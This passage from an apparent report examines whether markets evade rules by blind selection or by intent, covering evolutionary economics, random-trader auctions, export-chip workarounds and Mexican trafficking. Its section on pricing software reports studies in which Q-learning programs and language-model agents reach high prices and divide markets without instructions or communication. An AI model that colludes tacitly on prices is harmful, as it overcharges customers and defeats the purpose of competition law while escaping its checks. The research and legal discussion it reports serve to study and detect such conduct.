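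The patrols work like the admission rule. They explain why 31% of the remaining smugglers go by land, but not why any one of those 18 does, since all of them chose the route before the patrols began. A selection-based account can therefore be right about a market without explaining why a given person evades a rule. For example, a prosecutor who wants to know why a firm bought a tax shelter can't learn this from the fact that firms without shelters went bankrupt.

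The philosopher Karen Neander replied that Sober's picture leaves out cumulative selection. Complex traits arise in many steps over many generations. Once selection has made an early step common, a later mutation that builds on it is more likely to occur, because more organisms have the early step. Selection therefore helps explain how the trait came into existence as well as why it spread. A breeding population differs in this way from the classroom, where the admission rule has no effect on who learns to read next year.

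Cumulative selection could work in a market too, but it makes the next discovery more likely only if the successful method gains users, whether by expansion, recruitment or copying. Suppose each land smuggler has a 1% chance per season of stumbling on a further trick that only land smugglers can find. With 20 of them, the chance that at least one finds it is 18%. If the land route spreads to 200 people, the chance is 87%. But if patrols only remove sea smugglers, and the number going by land falls from 20 to 18, the chance drops to about 17%, even if the land route's share of smugglers rises. Other trafficking groups took up Mermelstein's delivery method, which added people who might improve it.

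Philosophers are still arguing, partly about what makes an organism in an imagined history the same individual as one in ours. Helgeson thinks both sides need to answer that question. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, thinks Sober's argument relies on a faulty test of what counts as explaining something. Most of this matters less for markets. An imagined organism may share no recent ancestor with the real one, but a landlord with a rent cap is plainly the same person as that landlord without one. So we can ask what Amrani's landlord would have done without the cap, and the answer depends on the landlord's reasons. Neander's point about accumulation applies to markets as it stands, provided successful methods pass from one user to the next without too much change.

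### Whether firms copy themselves well enough

Yudkowsky (2007), who also wrote the page on nearest unblocked strategies, uses the Price equation in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* to argue against the claim that companies evolve. Companies compete, fail and sometimes spin off new companies, but a spin-off may not resemble its parent much, because much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be duplicated. If the resemblance is gone after four generations, selection can't build up over more than four. DNA copies itself with only about one error per hundred million bases per generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage has time to spread through a population, which takes 768 generations in Yudkowsky's example. Another gene that depends on it can then arise.

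Without inheritance, selection only filters what already exists. Stars that explode soon after they form are less likely to be in the sky tonight, so long-lived stars are over-represented among those we see. But a long-lived star doesn't pass on its longevity to new stars, so nobody expects to find stars with intricate internal machinery for burning longer. Yudkowsky thinks companies are much the same. People design corporate features that would take hundreds or thousands of bits to specify (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), and whether the company then goes bankrupt adds a handful more.

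A cull that removes half of all designs supplies at most one bit of information. To pick one design out of a million, a market would need about twenty such culls, with the survivors copied accurately in between. KPMG's tax shelter BLIPS had several parts, all fitted to the wording of the tax code. Only two similar products came before it, and KPMG's staff revised those deliberately. Almost all of the fit between BLIPS and the tax code must therefore have come from the people who designed the shelter.

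The objection is much weaker when the way around a rule is simple and already exists. Choosing between an ordinary and a seasonal lease takes only one bit of information. A commenter on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* illustrated the general point with tiny robots that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If one mutation breaks a robot's circuit, its descendants could multiply without limit after one step of selection, though nothing complex has evolved. Similarly, a rule that removes 90% of one kind of contract and none of another can transform a market in one round of selection.

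Economists also reply that we should look at a company's routines rather than the company itself. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), gave the role of genes to routines, the regular ways in which a firm sets prices, hires people or decides what to research. A routine can outlast the people who carry it out, and a growing firm can repeat it in a new office, so it can spread even if the firm never produces another firm. Kenney's test of whether a trafficking group has learned relies on the same idea. *Confounded economic selection and how to measure it* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014) describes economic selection as the increasing predominance of superior routines.

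Economists in this tradition also require less than Yudkowsky does before they call a change evolution. Andersen and Holm write in *The signs of change in economic evolution* that the field has defined evolution as a change in a population's average characteristic since Nelson and Winter's early work. By that definition, the smugglers' move from 20% to 31% is evolution, whether or not selection could have built a submarine.

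Some routines are easier to copy accurately than others. An office culture is hard to copy, but anyone can reproduce a contract word for word, as KPMG did with its opinion letter on BLIPS. Legal forms may be the closest thing in business to DNA in how accurately they can be copied. This suggests that heredity in markets is a matter of degree. The philosopher Matt Gers has proposed grading mechanisms of inheritance this way, according to *Underqualified*, Hodgson and Knudsen's response to his review of their book. But accurate copying doesn't remove the shortage of generations. A tax shelter that its designers replace after a year has little time to accumulate anything by selection.

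The appeal to routines also changes what "selection" covers. In the smuggler example the unit was the smuggler, so the 20 who changed route counted as switching. If the unit is instead the route, considered as a practice that people copy from one another, then the land practice went from 20 users to 38, a fitness of 1.9, and the sea practice from 80 to 20, a fitness of 0.25. With those figures, the covariance term in the Price equation is 45.5 points, the whole of the rise, and the second term is zero. Selection's contribution goes from about a quarter of the change to all of it, even though the smugglers' behavior is the same in both calculations.

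Both calculations are correct, but only the first separates the two things people disagree about when they call circumvention mindless. If selection includes every smuggler's decision to take the land route, it explains nearly everything, but it no longer works "whatever anyone intended". To claim that a market shifts without anyone changing plans, one has to count people or firms and leave their decisions in the second term.

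Changing the unit can also make ancestry hard to trace. Nettle points out that if a song draws on a large share of all earlier songs, and on films and street noise, nobody can identify its parents or give their fitness a clear value. The same problem arises when an adviser designs a shelter after studying forty judgments and three rival products.

### Variants that somebody designed

People may have designed the variants that selection sorts, as KPMG's staff and the smugglers' boatbuilders did. If every variant in a market is somebody's plan for getting round a rule, it may seem odd to attribute the circumvention to selection.

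Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen (2006) argue in *Why we need a generalized Darwinism* that variation, selection and inheritance are indispensable for explaining how any population of varied, replicating things evolves. They want to apply these principles to social change, and they argue that the principles hold even when people act intentionally. On their view, Darwin's theory has to explain what happens to variants once they exist, but it can leave the origin of those variants to other theories. This is why the second half of their title adds that generalised Darwinism "is not enough". To explain a tax shelter in full, we would also need psychology and tax law.

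Hodgson and Knudsen's companion article, *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (2006), distinguishes two kinds of selection. Subset selection only removes some members of a population, as the patrols do. It uses up variety and eventually stops, because once every remaining smuggler goes by land there is no difference left for it to act on. If the patrols then moved to the land border, subset selection could not bring the sea route back. In generative selection, the survivors are copied imperfectly, so new variants keep appearing and the process can go on indefinitely. Neither kind rules out choice or guarantees improvement.

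The Price equation supports them on the narrow point that selection can act on variants people designed deliberately, because its covariance term does not depend on where the variants came from. If patrols catch a larger share of one builder's boats than of another's, that is selection, however hard both builders thought about their designs. Darwin introduced natural selection using the work of pigeon breeders, who also have purposes.

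But selection can be part of a process and still explain little of its result. Nettle would reserve the word "Darwinian" for cases where selection rather than transmission explains why things look well designed. In experiments that resemble the children's game of whispers, each participant receives a story or a pattern, reproduces it from memory and passes it to exactly one other person. No version has more successors than any other, so there is no selection. Yet within a few rounds the material develops regular structure that nobody intended, including grammar-like rules and common musical rhythms. Similarly, a chain of tax advisers who each adapt the previous adviser's scheme could end up with one that fits the law closely even if no earlier scheme had failed, although the advisers, unlike the participants, would be improving it on purpose.

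Nelson and Winter called their theory of firms Lamarckian, after Lamarck, the naturalist who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire in life. They chose the label because firms keep what they learn and search harder for something new when they are in trouble. A rule that cuts profits is one such trouble, so new variants tend to appear when firms need them and to be of a useful kind.

Alchian offers a way to judge how much design contributes. How common a practice becomes depends on the chance that someone tries it and the chance that it survives once tried. If people tried things blindly, the two chances would be unrelated, and selection alone would explain why successful practices became common. The more often people choose to try practices that will survive, the more their foresight contributes. Alchian thought that the two chances were related in practice, but doubted that the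 relation was close.

The cases in this report differ widely in how much they depended on selection rather than intent. British firms deliberately paid bonuses in wine because national insurance did not cover it, so they had made their choice before any tax inspector saw the bonuses. Mermelstein's group found its delivery method by luck, but the trials that followed were deliberate. Nobody had to design seasonal leases to escape the rent cap, but bankruptcy alone could have shifted landlords to them in a single year only if a great many ordinary landlords had left the market.

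In all of these cases, people supplied at least some of the variants with a purpose in mind, so none of them shows what selection could achieve on its own. Showing that requires removing purpose altogether, as in experiments where the traders are programs that make random offers.

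## Markets whose traders are programs

The idea of taking purpose out of a market predates the computers that now make it practical. Economists usually say that people buy less of a good when its price rises because they compare it with the alternatives. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker asked what would happen if they made no such comparison. His imaginary consumers spend their whole income on two goods, but divide it between them at random.

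In *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, Peck (2004) calculates that if people are equally likely to divide their income between two goods in any way, they spend half of it on each good on average. With income I, their average purchase of a good priced at p is therefore I/(2p). Peck also simulated 43 such buyers, each with an income of 100.

| Price | Average purchase in theory | Average in Peck's simulation |
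|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 42.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 22.7 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 14.5 |

Individual buyers are erratic. Of the 14 whose purchases Peck lists, four bought less after the price fell from 2 to 1. The group is still predictable, because a higher price shrinks the range of combinations that anyone can afford. This holds even if buyers' choices aren't spread evenly over that range. If people with an income of 100 spent 30% of it on the good on average, they would buy 30 units at a price of 1 and 15 at a price of 2. *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium* (Murray 2024) quotes Becker's conclusion that downward-sloping demand curves are as good evidence for irrational households as for rational ones.

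When the price of a good rises, these consumers buy less of it but don't shift their spending to other goods. If a tax doubles the price of one good, they buy half as much of it and the same amount of the other good as before. If a ban removes one good from the shops, they spend their whole income on the other. A ban that relies on fear of punishment would not change their spending, because they choose at random and take no account of prison. According to an Econlib article, Becker's argument covers only constraints that directly change what people can choose. Many of the rules that people get around, including tax law and drug law, work mainly through penalties.

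According to Langlois (2009) in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, the economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not removed rationality at all. Kirzner pointed out that Becker's consumers accept the going price, but somebody has to set that price and change it when goods run short. He thought that at least some of those people must be acting on purpose.

### Random offers in an auction

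Three decades later, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) let random traders set the prices too. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, they compared people with programs that made random offers. The project grew out of a course on program trading that Sunder taught after the 1987 stock market crash. Sunder (2022) writes in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that students who had struggled to write trading programs asked him to enter one as well. He and Gode wrote one whose strategy was a single line of code.

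The market, described in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012), was a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can both name prices at any time. Six buyers and six sellers each had a private list of what successive units were worth to them or would cost them. When a bid met or crossed an asking price, the two sides traded at whichever price was named first, and all other offers lapsed. Graduate business students traded for four minutes, and the programs for 30 seconds.

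The programs drew their price offers from the whole numbers between 1 and 200, with no memory and no view of the market. In one version they could offer any price, even one that would lose them money. In the other, a buyer's program never bid more than the unit was worth to it, and a seller's never asked for less than the unit's cost. Gode and Sunder tested both versions, and the students, under five patterns of supply and demand.

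They judged each market by its allocative efficiency, which is the traders' total gains as a share of the largest total possible. Suppose a seller can make one unit for $7, and two buyers value it at $19 and $13. Selling to the $19 buyer creates a gain of $12, the largest possible, so efficiency is 100%. Selling to the $13 buyer creates a gain of $6, so efficiency is 50%.

The students achieved about 99%, as did the random programs that could not trade at a loss. Random programs without that restriction achieved 90% or less. Sunder recalls that the two researchers spent months looking for mistakes in their software. They found many bugs, but correcting them didn't change the result.

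A program whose unit is worth 150 bids higher on average than one whose unit is worth 60, so it usually finds a seller sooner. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes how these early trades remove the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs, which narrows the range of prices at which the remaining traders can trade. Prices therefore drift during the trading day towards the level where supply equals demand.

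A simpler auction shows why random bidding does limited damage even when no trader is trying to be efficient. Suppose one buyer values the only unit at 1, many others value it at some lower figure, b, and each bids at random between 0 and their own value. With enough of the others, their best bid will be almost exactly b, so the first buyer loses the unit with probability b. The market then loses 1 − b, which makes the expected loss b(1 − b). This is at most a quarter, when b is one half. It is smaller when b is low because the others rarely win, and when b is high because little is lost if they do. Expected efficiency therefore can't fall below 75%, the floor that Sunder gives for an auction whose only rules are that bids are binding and the highest one wins.

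Models with random orders also explain a good deal about real exchanges. Ladley reports a study of the London Stock Exchange in which one such model accounted for 96% of the variation in the gap between buying and selling prices. The programs do worse where people can learn, because experienced people start near the right price when the same market reopens the next day, while the programs start over. When supply and demand are badly out of balance, prices among the programs can settle at the wrong level or not settle at all.

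### Who enforces the ban on losses

Gode and Sunder called the restriction on losses a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's rules. On that reading, nearly all of the efficiency came from the market rather than the traders.

Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that the restriction against trading at a loss belongs to the traders rather than to the market's rules. A market can reasonably stop buyers from bidding more money than they have. It has no reason to stop them from bidding more than the good is worth to them, and no way to do so, since it would have to question buyers about their valuations, search them and confiscate any extra cash. Buyers who turn down bad deals are exercising individual rationality, the economists' term for entering only trades that leave you no worse off. The programs did much worse without that restriction,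 so their results depended heavily on how the traders behaved. Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter had already proved in 1975 that random proposals lead to an efficient outcome under fairly general conditions, provided that nobody proposes a trade that would harm them.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converged. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 among the random programs and 1.70 among people in later periods. They ask whether anyone would say the price of wheat had settled if it sold for $624, then $371, then $736, and the day's last sale happened to be near the predicted price. A program that used past trades to estimate how likely an offer was to succeed, and chose its offers accordingly, reduced the standard deviation to 1.74.

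Paola Tubaro reached a similar conclusion in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*. The random programs don't maximise anything, but no trade leaves them worse off, and each program buys less at higher prices. For example, a program that bids at random between 0 and 100 will meet an asking price of 20 in 80% of its attempts, but an asking price of 80 in only 20%. Becker's individual consumers show no such regularity, because a single random choice can fall anywhere.

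The critics are right to class the restriction as a form of individual rationality, and Sunder now lists it among the "quite weak forms of individual rationality". It is very weak, since a program can obey it by comparing two numbers, without a plan or any beliefs about other traders. Gode and Sunder's experiment therefore shows that an orderly market does not need foresight, but not that it can do without a standard of gain and loss. People supplied that standard in the experiment by telling each program what its units were worth. Bankruptcy could enforce a similar standard, as in Alchian's argument, but only after traders had lost money.

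### A price ceiling that no trader notices

Becker's consumers and the random traders faced no rule that anyone might want to evade. In *Double Auction Dynamics*, Gode and Sunder (2003) added a price ceiling of 47, just above the level of 46.5 at which supply equals demand. Experiments with people in the early 1980s had found that ceilings like this affect a market while it is settling down, even though in theory they should change nothing, because everyone can still trade at 46.5. Prices start too low and climb, and some of the sellers' profit passes to the buyers. The experimenters had guessed that the ceiling changed people's bargaining tactics.

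Gode and Sunder's programs had no tactics to change. They went on drawing random numbers as before, and the auction rejected any above the price ceiling of 47. The average price fell from 46.5 to 45.01. The programs reproduced five of seven effects that researchers had seen in people. They could not reproduce the brief jump in prices after a ceiling is lifted, which depends on memory, or the effects of differences in bargaining skill, because every program bargained the same way.

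In the simplest case, one buyer values the good at 1 and one seller can make it for nothing. Random offers produce an average price of 0.5. If the auction rejects offers above a ceiling c, the remaining prices lie between 0 and c and average c/2. Even a ceiling of 0.9, well above 0.5, lowers the average to 0.45.

A ceiling can also change who gets the good. When a buyer who values it at only 0.4 joins the auction and the ceiling is 0.4 or lower, more of the keener buyer's bids break the rule and are rejected, because that buyer draws bids from a wider range. The less keen buyer is two and a half times as likely as the keener one to have a valid bid, and gets the good about 71% of the time. Efficiency drops from about 91% with no ceiling to around 56%. Anyone looking only at the sales might suspect the less keen buyer of exploiting the rule.

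Among people who already knew the market, by contrast, a price ceiling imposed after prices had settled had no effect. Gode and Sunder infer that experienced traders adjust their offers just enough to cancel it out. In these experiments, then, the ceiling distorts the market when traders don't react to it, and purposeful traders undo the distortion.

None of this is circumvention yet, because the programs had no forbidden result to reach and no other way to reach it. A small change would supply both. Suppose that landlord programs choose at random between an ordinary and a seasonal lease, then pick a random rent between €500 and €1,500, and that tenants accept every offer. Half of the leases are seasonal. If a cap then voids every ordinary lease above €1,000, half of the ordinary offers fail. The landlords who made them choose a lease type and rent again until their offers are valid, and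 two thirds of the leases end up seasonal. The seasonal leases still average €1,000 a month, against €750 for the ordinary ones. Leases have shifted towards the type the cap doesn't cover, although no landlord has gone bankrupt or had any information about the cap.

This is about as close to mindless circumvention as a market of people could come, and it depends on the seasonal lease being on the list from the start. Random traders can shift business from one existing option to another, but someone else has to supply the options. Gode and Sunder's traders, for example, can only name a price. They can't resell, bundle or rewrite a contract, because the experimenters left those moves out. Similarly, an employer choosing at random between cash and shares would never have paid a bonus in fine wine.

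### Programs that learn to charge more

Learning programs come closer to finding something that nobody gave them, and they have raised doubts about the ban on price-fixing. The ban exists because firms that stop competing can overcharge their customers, but it forbids only the agreement between them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that firms which coordinate without communicating are generally within the law. Firms that reach high prices without an agreement therefore cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent, generally without breaking it.

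In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues simulated two competing firms whose prices were set by separate programs. The details here come from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), which rebuilt the simulation. Each program picks one of 15 prices every period, based only on the two prices charged in the previous period, which can combine in 225 ways. If each firm chose its most profitable price for a single period, given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47. A monopoly that owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

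The programs use Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how valuable each price seems in each situation. After charging price p in situation s and earning a profit π, a program updates one entry:

Q(s, p) ← 0.85 × Q(s, p) + 0.15 × (π + 0.95 × the best entry for the next situation)

The new entry is mostly the old estimate, corrected a little by what just happened. The factor of 0.95 makes future profit count almost as much as present profit. The programs often try prices at random at first, then less and less, until each charges the price with the highest entry.

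Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages, but prices still settled well above the competitive level. In the 1,024 pairs of programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained, the average price was about 1.78, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and then both returned to their earlier prices. The researchers interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment like the one that sustains a human cartel, in which the threat of retaliation deters members from undercutting each other. If they are right, the programs learned on their own a scheme that cartel members secretly agree on.

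### Whether the programs threaten each other

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern of price cut, retaliation and recovery in nearly all of their pairs. They then switched the learning off and tested what the programs had learnt.

When a program's price was forced up to the monopoly level, which would benefit a cartel, its rival responded in 960 of the 1,024 pairs as it had to undercutting. Epivent and Lambin had reported the same response earlier. In 914 pairs, prices would have returned to their usual level from any starting point, so the recovery is not evidence that the programs were enforcing anything. When a program faced an opponent that did punish, by cutting its price permanently after being undercut once, the program undercut it anyway and incurred the punishment.

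Threats matter to a cartel because they make cheating unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues' one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of the pairs. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best way to cheat on each partner, and it raised profits by 17.5% on average. In every pair but one, at least one program could have gained by changing its behaviour, but high prices lasted because neither program tried the profitable alternative.

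Some caution is warranted because the main experiments stopped training after two million steps, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited for behaviour to become stable, and only five pairs of programs repeated the tests under the original conditions. Calvano and colleagues also reported that in about half of their sessions neither program could gain by deviating from the prices they had settled on, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute. Still, several other researchers have found high prices where punishment can't be the cause, including with programs too simple to retaliate.

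One such cause is that a Q-learning program updates only the entry for the price it actually charged. If it last tried a low price when its rival's price was also low, the entry records a poor profit, and once random exploration has ended, the program may never learn that the same price would now be profitable. Asker and colleagues found that programs which also estimate what the other prices would have earned end up competing. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that an even simpler method can produce high prices. Each firm fits a model of demand and then charges the price that is most profitable according to the model. If the model leaves out the competitor's price and the two prices happen to rise together, each firm loses few customers, wrongly concludes that they don't mind paying more, and raises its price again.

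These failed threats matter more to the question of whether circumvention can be mindless than successful ones would have. A program that punished cheats to protect a cartel would be acting much like an agent. Two programs stuck at a high price because neither has tried other prices are not acting that way, though customers pay the same in both cases.

The programs' habits are also very fragile. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate training runs, with learning still off, and the margin above the competitive price shrank by 80%. Each program had learnt to collude only with the particular partner it trained with. Calvano and colleagues had run the same test with learning on. The programs' extra profit fell from 85% of the possible maximum to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of further periods, during which a firm would be trading at real prices.

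### Petrol stations and language models

Results from simulated duopolies may not apply to actual shops. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that firms make much use of Q-learning to set prices, and cites work in which enough random exploration prevents collusion. Nearly all the research also concerns two sellers, and theory and laboratory experiments suggest that high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers.

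The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad and colleagues studied in the years when pricing software was spreading. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins in local markets with two stations rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. If the software merely helped a station judge its customers better, a single adopter should have gained too, so the result suggests softer competition between the programs. However, the researchers couldn't observe which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They also couldn't inspect the programs to tell whether any restraint was learnt or designed.

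Firms can now let a language model set prices, without long training against a rival. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer report that pricing agents built on these models reach high prices quickly and without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of their instructions affect how high the prices go. The researchers traced part of the effect to the models' concern about starting a price war. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that models selling several products divided the market between them without being instructed to and without any direct way to communicate.

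Language models are weaker evidence than Q-learning programs that markets can circumvent rules mindlessly. A Q-learning program starts with a table of numbers and has no concept of a competitor. A language model has learnt from human writing, including a great deal about price wars and how firms avoid them. When it keeps its price high, it may be applying a strategy that people devised. Because language models are sensitive to the wording of their instructions, the person who writes those instructions also influences prices, knowingly or not.

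### What the law forbids

The American cases on pricing software have so far involved an alleged agreement between people. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of confidential data from competing landlords. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement that restricts its use of such data. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents in this way. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends.

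These measures deal with competitors that use the same software or pool their data. California defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more persons use. Two shops that each train their own program, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulation, share neither an agreement nor an algorithm, so they probably fall outside both the new rules and the old one.

According to *Learning to Charge More*, the legal scholar and economist Joseph Harrington has proposed identifying collusion by looking for strategies of reward and punishment in the programs, rather than by looking at prices. That test would have worked for the programs Calvano and colleagues described, but if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, many programs would pass it while overcharging customers just as much. Another proposal is to audit the data a program has collected and check whether its prices make sense for a seller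 competing properly. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that such an audit would catch sellers whose programs make costly statistical mistakes as well as those whose programs have learnt to retaliate.

The simulated programs found plans for keeping prices high that their designers had neither written nor selected. A plan assigns one of 15 prices to each of 225 situations, and the number of possible plans has 265 digits. But every plan uses only those 15 prices, so the programs, like Gode and Sunder's traders, could not have invented a new kind of contract.

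The programs also didn't get round the ban on price-fixing in the way that KPMG got round the tax code, because the simulation contained no ban. They had no means of making an agreement, and they would have charged the same prices if cartels were legal. The law can influence only the firm's decision about how to set its prices. People make that decision, choose profit as the program's goal and decide what information it receives. A manager who would like to fix prices, knows that it is illegal and buys software in the hope of the same result has moved from a forbidden option to the nearest permitted one. Buying the same software to save staff time is not evasion, even if customers end up paying just as much. We can't tell from the German petrol margins which motive was more common.

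## Evidence on whether evaders are replaced, switch or plan ahead

When trade survives a rule, new traders may have replaced those who failed, the old traders may have switched methods when their usual ones became unprofitable, or they may have foreseen the rule and prepared for it. Random programs can imitate the first two, but not the third.

The social theorist Jon Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, gives a reason to treat preparation as special. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps immediately, but people can turn down a gain now because it would block a bigger one later (Elster calls this waiting). They can also accept a loss now because it leads to a later gain (an indirect strategy), or aim ahead of a moving target, as a hunter aims in front of a bird.

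Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, defines two kinds of planning ahead by describing a machine that can do neither. It receives mutations one at a time, accepts each one that is an improvement and rejects the rest. Suppose form B of a protein is better than form A, and form C is better still but can be reached only from A. If B comes up first, the machine accepts it and can no longer reach C. Now suppose B is worse than A, and C can be reached only through B. The machine rejects B and never reaches C. A landlord can pass up a gain now, or accept a loss, for the sake of a larger gain later. One who expects a rent cap to end soon may leave a flat empty instead of signing a five-year lease, and one who wants to let to tourists may first spend a year's rent on furniture and permits.

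Luck can also turn a temporary loss into a later gain. Elster grants that an inferior variant sometimes lasts long enough to give rise to a better one, and a company with savings can likewise survive a bad year it never planned. He claims that selection has no mechanism for doing this regularly. One such case therefore proves little, but a trade that repeatedly takes losses that lead to later gains probably includes people who can foresee those gains.

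Elster doubts that selection explains much about modern firms, because their surroundings change too fast for a process that improves by small steps. He thinks firms that anticipate change are more likely to succeed. Large companies can also use political influence to alter their surroundings. For an earlier age of small, fiercely competing firms, he says nobody knows how much selection mattered. He supports these claims with argument, not measurement.

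### Signs of planning

Four kinds of behaviour are hard to explain without somebody's foresight:

- **Moving before a rule takes effect.** A rule can't bankrupt anyone before it applies, so an early shift comes from people who expect it, unless the shift was under way for some other reason. Mid-term lets in Barcelona, which began to climb when Spain announced its housing law, may be an example.
- **Fitting a product to the wording before anyone has been caught.** If suppliers varied their products blindly, some would land on each side of the legal limit, and enforcement would then remove the forbidden ones. When the first new products all sit just inside the limit, somebody has read it.
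- **Jumping to a distant substitute**, especially one that loses money at first.
- **Trying to change the rule.** Selection sorts traders by how well they do under a rule. A trader who lobbies against it has understood that the rule is the problem.

Evaders can act intentionally without showing these signs. Elster notes that firms in trouble mostly search close to what they already do, since they can't afford large changes. Amrani's landlord clearly acted on purpose, but waited for the cap, chose the nearest substitute and, as far as anyone knows, lobbied nobody.

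### Chips made to fit under a limit

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, the rule covered only chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and score at least 4800 on computing power. The score was calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

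A designer could therefore leave the computing power alone and slow down the connection. Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, did this to its A100, which exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. The resulting A800, made for China, ran at 400 gigabytes per second with its other main specifications virtually unchanged, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. Nvidia later turned its newer H100 into the H800 in the same way.

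Nvidia had a strong motive and moved quickly. In August 2022 it disclosed that the first US restrictions put about $400 million of quarterly sales at risk (Fortune, 2023). By early November, two of China's leading server manufacturers were building machines with the A800, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. SemiAnalysis estimated shipments of the two modified chips at hundreds of thousands.

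The same company sold a slightly different product to much the same customers, and nobody had to lose a cargo or go out of business first. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* noted that Intel cut down one of its own chips for China in a similar way. At least two established firms therefore switched.

The chips were legal, but they defeated much of the rule's purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, believed that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Nvidia wanted sales and may not have cared what its customers trained, but it certainly knew where the limit was.

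On 17 October 2023, BIS responded by dropping connection speed from its test, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. The new test considered a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether it was meant for data centres. Rhodium Group, a research firm, explains that a chip with total performance below 4800 could still be restricted if its density was above 5.92. Exporters of chips just under the new limits had to notify BIS in advance and wait up to 25 days for an answer, according to a memo from the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023).

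Rhodium Group pointed out that a chipmaker selling to China now had to estimate the risk that BIS would change the figures again after watching the industry's workarounds. This is Elster's moving target, except that BIS, which moves it, also has foresight. Nvidia followed with another chip for China, the H20, which The Fab's *The October 2023 Reload* describes as part of a cycle of workaround and response.

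Nvidia also tried to change the rule. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, lobbied for months before the US eased its policy on the more powerful H200 in January 2026 and began to consider licence applications case by case. Selling chips under licence is not circumvention, but the lobbying is a fourth sign of planning, and Nvidia had already shown the second.

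Planning ahead did not secure the trade in AI chips with China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but its records marked them all "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). Deliveries were still negligible in July, when Washington and Beijing were both scrutinising the sales (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume.

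Intention is unusually easy to see in this case because the government published a number and a company published its product specifications. Drug traffickers publish no such information, so researchers have to infer what they did from killings, seizures and satellite pictures of fields.

### Mexican drug routes after close elections

In December 2006 Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderón, began sending troops against drug traffickers. The effects of such a crackdown are hard to measure because governments may crack down where they already expect trouble. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, addressed this problem by studying close mayoral elections. Mayors from Calderón's party, the PAN, were more likely than others to ask the federal government for help against traffickers, but towns where the PAN narrowly won should otherwise resemble those where it narrowly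 lost.

Dell's main sample consists of elections from 2007 and 2008 in which the winner and runner-up were within five percentage points of each other. The PAN won 70 of these elections and lost 82. The municipalities where it won did not differ significantly from those where it lost on any of 25 characteristics, including population, income and distance from the United States.

Mexican municipalities where the PAN narrowly won the mayor's office had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 inhabitants, after the mayor took office, than those where it narrowly lost. Across Mexico, traffickers killed by other traffickers made up more than 85% of such deaths. The increase was about 31 per 100,000 where a major trafficking organisation bordered a rival's territory, and about 9, which could be due to chance, where it bordered an ally's. Dell concludes that crackdowns weakened the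 local group and that rivals then tried to seize its territory.

This is good evidence that traffickers try to replace each other, though we can't tell from the killings who won. It does little to support a mindless process, because the rivals saw a weakness and attacked, whereas the patrols in the smuggler example simply removed people. Dell suggests that the rivals may have been investing for the long run, since a territory under a crackdown is worth little until the crackdown ends. That would be an indirect strategy in Elster's sense. Dell adds that they may have underestimated how long the fighting would last.

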